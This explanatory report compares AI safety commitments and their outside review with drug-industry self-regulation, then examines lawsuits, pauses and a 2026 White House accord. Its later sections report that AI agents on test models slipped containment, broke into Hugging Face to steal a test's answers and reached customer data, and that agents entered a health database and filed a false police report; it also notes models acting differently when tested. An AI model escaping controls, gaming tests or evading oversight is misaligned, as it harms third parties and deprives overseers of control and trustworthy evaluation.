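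Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and published METR's assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a score based only on the public report would have given that monitoring too much credit.

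Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check it against Anthropic's records. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They began the work before Anthropic promised outside evaluators much deeper access in September, and did not have that access.

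METR saw more material for two documents it published on November 5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company's duties under a safety framework often depend on the judgment of whether such a threshold has been crossed.

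The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of such access. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

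In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim of very low risk in its February report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and issued an updated review that took the planned changes into account. Criticism can improve a document if it comes before the document is final, but scorecards usually arrive months later.

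### Missing, weak and false documents

A company can fail to publish a document, publish a weak or false one, or do something unsafe that no document mentions. The methods differ in which of these failures they can detect.

| Method | Missing document | Weak document | False document | Unsafe practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no scoring, as by Wang and colleagues and Wan and colleagues | Yes, if scorers know to look for it | Partly | No | Only if the company discloses it |
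| Expert grading, as by the Future of Life Institute | Yes, if the experts know to look for it | Yes | Only if someone exposes it | Only if it becomes public |
| Review with private material, as by METR | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

If a company wrote that outside experts had tested its final model when they had tested an earlier version, Wang and colleagues would give it the point. The Future of Life Institute would probably give it credit too, because it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. The institute also uses investigative journalism, so a leak might correct the error. A reviewer with the testing records could find the error by comparing the dates, but one with only the company's internal report might not.

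Unsafe practice is even harder to find. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A scorer in late 2025 would have read that Anthropic had such filters and given it full credit. The gap became public only because Anthropic described it in its August risk report.

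That disclosure creates a problem for anyone who grades companies on their incidents. A company that looks for its own failures and publishes them will appear less safe than one that never looks. Drug registries partly address this, because a company gets credit for reporting a trial whether or not the trial succeeded. An AI scorecard could similarly give separate marks for the failure and for the disclosure.

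Even an honest report can be wrong if the model behaves differently during tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behavior, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve this. This is one analyst's argument, but if it is right, more disclosure will expose weak and missing documents without necessarily revealing a dangerous model.

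### Companies' objections

Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and some conflict with the scores. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues credited this under public reporting, but for information sharing they counted only what companies shared beyond public disclosure. Meta's reading is defensible, since anything it publishes reaches governments and rival companies. But if publication were enough, the commitment to share information would add almost nothing to the separate commitment to report publicly.

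Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for finding security flaws. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because the company had not specified that the program covered its AI systems. If the program did cover them, Salesforce could have earned the point by adding a sentence to its website. A zero of this kind is easy to correct and is weak evidence about a company's safety.

The objection about secrecy is more serious, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and some information about risks may belong to a government or another company. Wang and colleagues accept this, but for each indicator of weight security they found at least one company that had published evidence, so some disclosure must be possible. The Future of Life Institute did not try to assess how companies protect their weights. This avoids penalizing a company for sensible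 secrecy, but it also leaves a major safety promise out of the grade.

Some companies can fairly complain that a promise didn't suit them. Companies that mostly do not develop models still scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues agree that such commitments made little sense for these companies and recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role. But the companies chose to sign and could have asked for other terms.

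People could also dispute what the scorers value. The Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators include whether a company completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could reject the statement for respectable reasons and still test its models carefully. The experts on the grading panel may give these two indicators little weight, but nobody outside the panel can check how much they affected a grade.

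### What a registry of models would add

All of these methods miss reports that nobody knows to look for. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, scored 13, and considered only each company's flagship model. Wang and colleagues also considered only flagship models when an indicator concerned a model. Neither team could calculate what share of all new models came with a safety report, because nobody knows how many models there are.

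Suppose a company trains 12 models in a year, tests them all and publishes thorough reports on only the four that did best. An outsider who doesn't know about the other eight would calculate a reporting rate of 100%, when the true rate is 33%. Publication bias in the drug industry was hidden in the same way until researchers could compare journals with the FDA's files.

A list of released models would help, but it would leave out some of the most important ones. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Such a model can still cause harm if it acts against its developers' intentions while working inside the company, or if someone steals it. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and they can't tell how many similar models other companies have.

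A useful registry would therefore need an entry for each model above a certain size or capability before the company starts using it internally. The entry would give the date, the planned tests and the results that would make the company add safeguards or stop. The company would add the actual results later. Researchers could then divide the number of models with reported results by the number with results due, as they do for clinical trials. They could also check whether a company had quietly replaced a test its model failed with one it passed, much as journal editors use trial registries to catch a switched primary outcome.

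Deciding what needs a registry entry would be harder for AI models than for clinical trials. A trial has a protocol and a first patient, while a company may release several versions of a model, adjust each one and combine them with other software. If every small change needed an entry, the registry would fill up with trivial records. If only entirely new models needed one, a company could avoid registering a major upgrade by calling it an adjustment. The rule could instead depend on how much computing power a company had added or how much the model's test results had changed, but companies would then have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

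Companies would probably object that an early entry reveals their plans to competitors, as drug companies did in 2005 about the names and primary outcomes of their trials. The registry could withhold sensitive fields for a fixed period but still publish the entry's existence and date, which would preserve the count.

A voluntary registry could also fail as the early drug registries did. Companies might leave models out, or describe a test in terms as vague as "investigational drug". Researchers found unregistered drug trials by checking the FDA's approval files, but AI developers don't have to submit every model to an agency whose files could be checked in the same way. Cloud providers' records of very large computing jobs might help reveal unregistered models, if the providers agreed to share them or a government required it.

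## How the drug industry polices its own advertising

The drug industry's promises about clinical trials had no referee, but many of its advertising codes do. In several European countries, the industry pays people to judge complaints about drug promotion, publish their rulings and charge the companies that lose. (In the US the FDA polices drug advertising itself, alongside industry codes on consumer advertising and gifts to doctors.)

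The British drug industry wrote its advertising code in 1958, and the Swedish industry followed in 1969. Both codes require advertising claims to be accurate and balanced, and companies must be able to support them with evidence. The codes also prohibit companies from promoting a drug before regulators approve it and from advertising prescription drugs to the public. Industry groups and regulators have praised both systems as effective self-regulation.

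### A complaint from start to finish

In the UK, complaints go to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) set up in 1993. Anyone may complain, even anonymously, but a drug company complaining about a rival must first try to settle the matter with that rival. A PMCPA staff member then decides whether there is a case to answer. The PMCPA received 262 complaints in 2025, of which 100 went ahead and 70 did not concern a drug company, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

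Each case needs a ruling from at least two panel members who did not prepare it, and the complainant has to show that a breach is more likely than not. Either side can appeal to a board chaired by an independent lawyer. The ABPI appoints the whole board, which includes drug company executives, but independent members must outnumber the executives in every case.

A company that loses a case must promise to stop the activity and avoid repeating it. It also pays £5,000 for each allegation upheld, or £13,000 if it appeals and loses. The PMCPA's *Administrative charges* says these charges "are not fines", because they are meant to cover the cost of handling complaints. A company also pays if its complaint about a rival fails, but doctors and members of the public pay nothing. The PMCPA publishes a report on every completed case. It also advertises in the medical press any breach of Clause 2, which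 covers conduct that discredits the industry.

In Sweden, two committees run by the trade group Lif rule on complaints about drug advertising. Under Lif's *Ethical Rules for the Pharmaceutical Industry in Sweden* (2026), the first has three to five members, including at least one doctor, and hears complaints from individuals, companies and associations. The second hears appeals, as well as complaints from public authorities. It has a lawyer as chair, six members from drug companies, two doctors and three representatives of the public. A company must obey the first committee's ruling while it appeals. Both committees publish their final decisions and can charge companies up to SEK 500,000, roughly €45,000.

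A drug company in Sweden must ask a competitor to stop a promotion before reporting it. When Almirall complained in April 2025 about Leo Pharma's promotion of an eczema drug, it attached its request and Leo's reply, according to Lif's case report.

The Swedish committee also looks for breaches itself, and companies have to send it copies of much of their advertising. British companies have to submit their material only when the PMCPA asks for it. One company sent the Swedish committee a film about Vanflyta, a leukemia drug, and the committee objected because the film described the benefit only in relative terms, as a 22% reduction in the risk of death (Lif). Such a figure can mislead because a fall from 50 deaths to 39 is a 22% reduction whether it happens among 100 patients or 10,000.

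### More than one breach a week

*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) reports that between 2004 and 2012 the UK self-regulatory bodies upheld 597 cases and the Swedish bodies 536, more than one a week in each country. Misleading claims were the most common breach in both countries. About a fifth of the upheld cases were serious by the industry's own standards. Seven companies each had more than ten serious breaches across the two countries: Pfizer, Bayer, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk, Novartis, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly.

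The similar totals might suggest that companies behaved about equally well in both countries. But the complaints came from very different places.

| Source of complaint, 2004–2012 | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| The industry body's own monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Drug companies | 243 (26%) | 255 (28%) |
| Health professionals | 370 (40%) | 68 (7%) |
| Other individuals | 192 (21%) | 34 (4%) |
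| The national medicines regulator | 7 (1%) | 99 (11%) |
| Other sources | 119 (13%) | 30 (3%) |

The number of recorded breaches depends on how hard people look as well as on how companies behave. If the Swedish examiner had monitored as little as the PMCPA did, Sweden would have had about half as many complaints. The PMCPA was supposed to monitor advertising too, and we can't tell how many more breaches it would have found if it had.

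The method of searching also affects which breaches are found. In the UK, 17 of the 100 serious cases involved the rules on meetings, hospitality and sponsorship, while none of Sweden's 101 serious cases involved its rules on gifts and hospitality. Swedish companies may have been more restrained, but an examiner who reads advertisements won't find out about a champagne reception unless somebody who was there complains. The UK keeps complainants' names confidential, while Sweden generally doesn't. The UK received 45 complaints from current or former industry employees, and Sweden received none.

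Even a fall in breaches is hard to interpret. Upheld cases in Sweden fell by 23% between 2004 and 2012, but the number of advertisements that companies submitted fell by 41%, so upheld cases per submitted advertisement rose by about 30%. The PMCPA (2026) said in an August consultation document that it wants to examine more material without waiting for a complaint. If it does, it will probably find more breaches, even if British advertising gets no worse.

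### Antidepressant advertising in Sweden

A count of upheld cases doesn't show how many misleading advertisements doctors saw. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* (Zetterqvist and Mulinari, 2013) matched every antidepressant advertisement in Sweden's main medical journal from 1994 to 2003 to the industry's rulings. There were only 23 rulings against companies, but 247 of the 722 advertisements (34%) broke the code, because the same claims often appeared in several advertisements and each advertisement could run many times.

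That 34% share is far higher than the overall Swedish figures suggest. In 2012, for example, companies submitted 2,715 pieces of advertising of all kinds, and the Swedish bodies never upheld more than 73 cases in any year of the later study, which is fewer than three per 100 pieces. One ruling can cover many printed advertisements, which explains part of the difference. Antidepressants were also an unusually competitive market, so the 34% may not apply to other drugs.

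The rulings did change what companies printed. In 20 of the 23 cases, the company stopped using the claim by the deadline, usually two or three weeks after the ruling. In the other three, companies kept printing the claims after the deadline, in one case for 88 weeks, and the industry bodies did not reprimand them again. Rulings also came late, half of them at least 15 weeks after the claim first appeared and a quarter at least 47 weeks after.

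Zetterqvist and Mulinari also looked for questionable claims that the industry bodies had let pass. In some advertisements, companies claimed that 75% or more of patients responded to a drug. In the trials that companies had submitted to the Swedish regulator, the average response rate was 48% on antidepressants and 32% on placebo. Companies printed such general claims 136 times without a ruling against them. Individual studies supported some of the claims, so a company could have defended them, but the code prohibited citing a study without reservation if other studies contradicted it.

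### When a breach pays

A company that cares only about profit will break a rule when the extra profit is larger than the expected penalty, or G > p × F. Here G is the extra profit from running a misleading campaign instead of an honest one, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is the total cost of getting caught.

In an invented example, a misleading campaign would earn a company £400,000 more than an honest one. The company has a 25% chance of losing a case, which would cost it £20,000. The expected penalty is therefore £5,000, so the misleading campaign is still more profitable. Better monitoring alone wouldn't change that, because the company would still gain £380,000 if it were certain to lose the case. With a 25% chance of losing, the penalty would have to exceed £1.6 million to make the honest campaign more profitable.

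A faster ruling helps by reducing the gain. If the £400,000 arrived evenly over 40 weeks, a company that had to stop after 15 weeks would earn only £150,000. Publicity could help more. If doctors who read the ruling prescribed less of the company's medicine, costing it £2 million in profit, the expected penalty would rise to £505,000 and the original campaign would no longer be profitable.

The actual charges are small. Zetterqvist and colleagues calculated that from 2009 to 2012 the charges averaged €765,000 a year for the UK industry and €447,000 for the Swedish industry. That was 0.0051% of sales in the UK and 0.014% in Sweden. In the antidepressant study, the charges added 11% to the cost of the offending advertisements and equaled 0.009% of antidepressant sales.

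These charges are too small to deter a company that stands to gain much from a breach, so deterrence has to come mainly from publicity, which the PMCPA has called its main sanction. Neither study measured how much business a company loses after a ruling, so we don't know whether publicity is enough. Repeated breaches suggest that it often isn't. Bayer, for example, kept claiming in Sweden that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly, despite three successive rulings against the claim.

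Larger penalties might not solve the problem either. Zetterqvist and colleagues report that US authorities recovered nearly $10.5 billion in whistleblower suits between January 2009 and September 2012, or 0.8% of prescription drug sales. That share is more than 50 times Sweden's and 150 times the UK's, yet some critics argued that illegal marketing was still profitable.

The formula also assumes that someone at the company weighed the costs and benefits. In one UK case, a Lilly sales representative, apparently without the company's approval, implied that funding for a post in the local diabetes service might be at risk unless a hospital used more of Lilly's insulin. A larger penalty can prevent such a breach only if it leads managers to train and supervise staff better.

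### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

The ABPI's most severe penalties are suspension and expulsion. In March 2023 it suspended Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, for two years. *Novo Nordisk industry membership reinstated* (Eckford, 2025) reports that this was only the eighth sanction this severe in four decades.

Novo Nordisk had sponsored courses, offered on LinkedIn, that taught health professionals how to set up a weight-loss service. The appeal board concluded that the courses were a disguised, large-scale campaign for the company's weight-loss drug Saxenda, and that the company had knowingly paid for it, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group*. The PMCPA had ruled against Novo Nordisk for something similar in 2009, when the company promoted Victoza, which has the same active ingredient, at sponsored meetings disguised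 as scientific ones.

The investigation ran from June 2021 to November 2022, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*. The suspension came 21 months after the complaint. Novo Nordisk temporarily lost its membership in the trade group, but the group had no power to stop it from selling medicines. Around the same time, the company won public funding in England for Wegovy, its newer weight-loss drug.

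The suspension did bring close scrutiny. The PMCPA audited Novo Nordisk's procedures, and the ABPI (2025) restored the company's membership in March 2025 after finding "clear, significant, and sustained improvements". Novo Nordisk said it had considerably strengthened its compliance processes. Few of the industry's other sanctions put this much pressure on a company to change how it works.

However, the PMCPA's annual report lists Novo Nordisk among the companies that breached Clause 2 in cases from complaints received in 2024, while the suspension was still in force. The complaint may have concerned older conduct, so this doesn't prove that the reforms failed. The attention on weight-loss drugs also probably makes people more likely to report their makers. Still, the breach is a reason not to rely only on the trade group's verdict.

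### The case for self-policing

Supporters of these systems argue that the industry can act faster than a government and has more expertise. They also say that rivals have a strong incentive to report each other, that published rulings shame offenders, and that a regulator can step in if self-regulation fails.

The record on speed is mixed. The Swedish examiner said that most rulings came within a month of a complaint, so much of the delay in the antidepressant cases probably came before anyone complained. Cases that the examiner found through monitoring moved faster than the rest. In the UK, cases from 2024 took an average of 52 weeks, long enough for many campaigns to end. The PMCPA has been clearing its backlog, which fell from 155 cases at the start of 2025 to 65 in mid-2026, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so newer cases should move faster. Government regulators may not be faster,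 though. Zetterqvist and Mulinari cite a review of 19 American consumer advertisements in which the FDA acted an average of eight months after an advertisement first appeared.

The people who make the rulings know the subject. The Swedish examiner was a doctor, and the UK panel includes pharmacists and lawyers. But their expertise didn't stop the inflated antidepressant claims. The Swedish regulator didn't complain either, though it had the trial data needed to challenge the claims, so the problem wasn't limited to the industry's own staff.

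When parties appealed the PMCPA panel's rulings on complaints from 2024, the appeal board overturned almost half of them (19 of 40). The PMCPA points out that the parties accepted, or the board upheld, 98% of all the panel's rulings on those complaints. That figure is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because nobody appealed 96% of the rulings.

Competing drug companies are useful critics of each other's advertising when their interests conflict. The industry bodies ruled against 15 of the 28 different antidepressant advertisements that compared one drug's effectiveness with another's. They took no action against the 16 advertisements that exaggerated how well a drug worked without naming a competitor. Zetterqvist and Mulinari suggest that companies had little reason to complain about claims that helped them all sell antidepressants.

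British companies also seem to report each other less than they used to. Companies made 26% of complaints between 2004 and 2012, but rivals brought only nine of the 100 cases that went ahead in 2025. Some companies may be settling disputes privately, which can stop a misleading advertisement sooner but leaves no public record.

The published rulings are the best feature of both systems. They name the company, describe the breach and explain the decision, and Zetterqvist and colleagues could not have done their research without them. People who score AI companies' safety promises have mostly had to rely on what the companies choose to disclose. But publication doesn't seem to have stopped the largest drug companies from offending again. Five of the seven with the most serious breaches in 2004–2012 also breached Clause 2 in cases from 2024: Pfizer, Bayer, GlaxoSmithKline (now GSK), Novo Nordisk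 and AstraZeneca. Large companies run more campaigns and so have more chances to break the rules, but they also have long experience in following them.

The regulator's role varies by country. Sweden's regulator made 99 complaints in nine years, while the UK's made seven but also investigated some advertisements itself. British companies can refuse to accept the PMCPA's authority, and the PMCPA then refers complaints about them to the regulator. Some have left the system during a case against them, which can delay any action. In August 2026 the PMCPA proposed that companies remain liable for complaints it received before they gave notice of leaving, partly to discourage them from leaving over a ruling they dislike.

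### A code with the law behind it

Neither system shows what companies would do without a law, because misleading drug advertising is illegal in both countries. The medicines regulators have delegated much of the enforcement to the industry, which Zetterqvist and colleagues call "delegated" self-regulation. In Sweden, companies also have a contractual duty to follow the code and the committees' decisions (Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2025* (2025)). The decisions aren't legally binding in themselves, but courts typically use them as standards of fair marketing, according to Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026).

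A purely voluntary code would probably do worse, since companies broke these rules every week even though a regulator could have taken over. But the law may also have weakened the codes, because companies and officials may each watch less carefully if they assume someone else is watching. The UK's two monitored complaints in nine years suggest this.

The best test of voluntary restraint would be whether companies follow the parts of the codes that go beyond the law as well as they follow the parts that mirror it. If they did, that would be good evidence that an industry's promises can influence its conduct without a statute. The PMCPA distinguishes clauses that mirror UK law from those that set a higher standard. Zetterqvist and colleagues sorted breaches by clause, but they did not separate the two kinds.

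## What makes AI companies keep, change or drop their promises

In Britain and Sweden, drug industry panels hear complaints against companies and charge the ones that lose. AI companies have no such panel for broken promises and respond instead to the looser pressures of bad publicity, competition, accidents and lawsuits. Several of these usually act at once, but the order of events can help show which ones mattered, as can whether companies under the same pressure behaved alike. The companies' own explanations are useful but not decisive, because a company can pick the most flattering one.

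### Publicity and late safety reports

In July 2023 Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish a safety report for every significant new model within scope. They set no deadline and left the scope unclear, and both gaps mattered in the spring of 2025.

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the world's most capable models, without a report. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short report on April 16. Outside experts complained that the report gave little detail and didn't mention Google's safety framework. That August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

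Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available only in June, so the report came out about two months earlier than Google had indicated. Publicity best explains the early publication, but it doesn't explain why Google wrote a report at all, since the company had already accepted that it owed one.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, and published no report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. Whether this broke the 2023 promise depends on what "current industry frontier" meant. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, which the White House text listed as part of the frontier in July 2023, but several companies had released stronger models since then. A month later OpenAI opened a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1. The page contained much less than a full report, and OpenAI may have been planning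 it before anyone complained.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a date that it had set for itself. It had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft that covered only unspecified future models, and said a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published the framework on August 20, more than three months late.

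The threat of law fits xAI's timing better than the criticism in May. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, and xAI had just said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which calls for such a framework. But xAI also drew new criticism in July for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and it published that report in August too. The evidence doesn't show which pressure mattered more.

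### Competition and Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made one of the most demanding promises in the industry, to pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. It dropped that promise in the third version of the policy, issued in February 2026. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take whatever its rivals do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry should take. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed.

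Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. The argument is that a pause makes the world safer only if it delays dangerous models. If one company stops, the others will still build those models, and the company that stopped will have less influence over how the industry handles them. Anthropic's other reasons were that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that a single company might be unable to implement the old policy's strictest safeguards, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

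Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the new emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. Another objection is that every company can make Anthropic's argument. The old promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company. If each company instead refuses to stop until the others do, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer a general pause.

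There is some evidence that competition was the real reason. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios reported that by the summer of 2026 four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause, which suggests a pressure common to the industry. Anthropic's later conduct is also consistent with its explanation, since a company that objects only to stopping alone would likely support a collective slowdown. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the loudest calls for the industry to slow down.

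But a company that had found its promise too burdensome could behave the same way. Outsiders don't know how close Anthropic was to a pause under the old policy. If it was close, the revision let it avoid choosing between a damaging pause and an open breach. The weak threat of law also played a part, because a law that held every company to the same standard would have removed the disadvantage Anthropic cited.

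### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. These agents ran on experimental OpenAI models whose hacking abilities the company was testing, and they bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

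None of the eight White House commitments of 2023 required a company to contain a model during a test. The companies had promised to look for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights from theft, but they could keep both promises even if a model broke into someone else's computers. OpenAI had made broader assurances elsewhere. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

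Competition may have contributed to the failure. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that staff had raised security concerns months earlier while executives were calling for faster testing.

On August 18, Axios reported that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. Companies had long described such a step as too costly to take alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes more changes. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another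 before release.

The break-in best explains the first pause. OpenAI didn't cite an earlier promise that required it to stop, and California had not yet announced an investigation. Fear of the law could still have contributed, because Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a blog's summary of a Politico report.

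The second pause is stronger evidence that the company's behavior had changed. If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI carried on through several warning signs before July, but in September it stopped its most important work for 11 days after what seems to have been a smaller incident. By then, though, California was investigating, so both the July incident and the fear of a lawsuit gave OpenAI reason to pause. Fifteen states were also demanding answers about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, though they had no power to order a pause.

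Legal powers had a clearer effect on disclosure. OpenAI told California's investigators, who could issue subpoenas, about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. Some of the difference could come from how the company defined an incident. Bonta complains that the investigators still got too little, mainly public material and redacted messages.

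### When a broken promise counts as deception

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI assured customers and the public that its testing was safe, and that these assurances were misleading because the company didn't follow its own internal policies. New York's 2004 suit over Paxil had a similar legal basis.

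Under the California law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statement. What matters most is the kind of statement the company made:

- "We test our models in a sealed environment" describes a present practice, so evidence that the environment leaked could show that it was false or misleading.
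- "We will test every new model" is about the future. If the company fails to do it, the promise was not necessarily deceptive when made, unless the company never intended to keep it.
- "We care about safety" is so general that a court would probably treat it as ordinary sales talk.

Most of the White House commitments are promises about the future, and many are vague. OpenAI's alleged statements about its test environments are easier to challenge because they concern facts at the time they were made. Vague claims also weaken some earlier complaints. In October 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. The complaint challenged, among other things, OpenAI's claim to advance "safe and beneficial" AI, which is hard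 to prove false.

OpenAI could argue that its safety statements were contributions to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made the same argument when it was sued over its public defense of working conditions at its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, so people could sue over them if they were false or misleading. Nike settled before any court decided whether its statements were true. The case is therefore a precedent for suing a company over public statements about its own conduct, but it doesn't show that such a suit would succeed.

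Bonta also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the public shares. This claim concerns the danger itself and could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything. California could therefore win without a court treating a broken promise as deception.

The penalty OpenAI would face if it lost is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. California courts have sometimes accepted high counts. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic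 implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. An order would matter even if the fine were small, because OpenAI could not revise it as it can its own policy.

OpenAI faces other suits that rest partly on its public statements. The Florida Attorney General had already sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Gizmodo reports that the state accuses OpenAI of falsely marketing ChatGPT as safe. Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, all nonprofits, sued five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that got into an Australian government health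 database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties.

A company can also become liable for breaking its own safety framework if a law requires it to follow that framework. California has such a law for large developers that publish frameworks, and in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Fortune, 2026). Altman had said the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and described the relevant wording in its framework as ambiguous. Under such a law, whether a company acted legally can depend on how a vague sentence in its own policy is interpreted.

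This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. A lawyer who reviews a safety policy before publication may change "we will" to "we aim to" to reduce the company's legal risk. Drug companies had a similar option with trial registries, where a vague outcome measure was harder to hold against them later. A company might accept stricter terms when it is negotiating for something it wants. According to Shopifreaks, OpenAI made some security commitments in a binding agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta in 2025, when it needed clearance for a corporate restructuring. The commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety.

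It is too early to know whether the November suits changed anything. OpenAI had already announced the first pause and completed the second before California sued, so the suit can't have caused either, though the investigation and the risk of a suit could have contributed to what OpenAI did in September. Investors may add to that pressure. Duball notes that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Shareholders can also bring claims against a listed company that misdescribes its safety practices.

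### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

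The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
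3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

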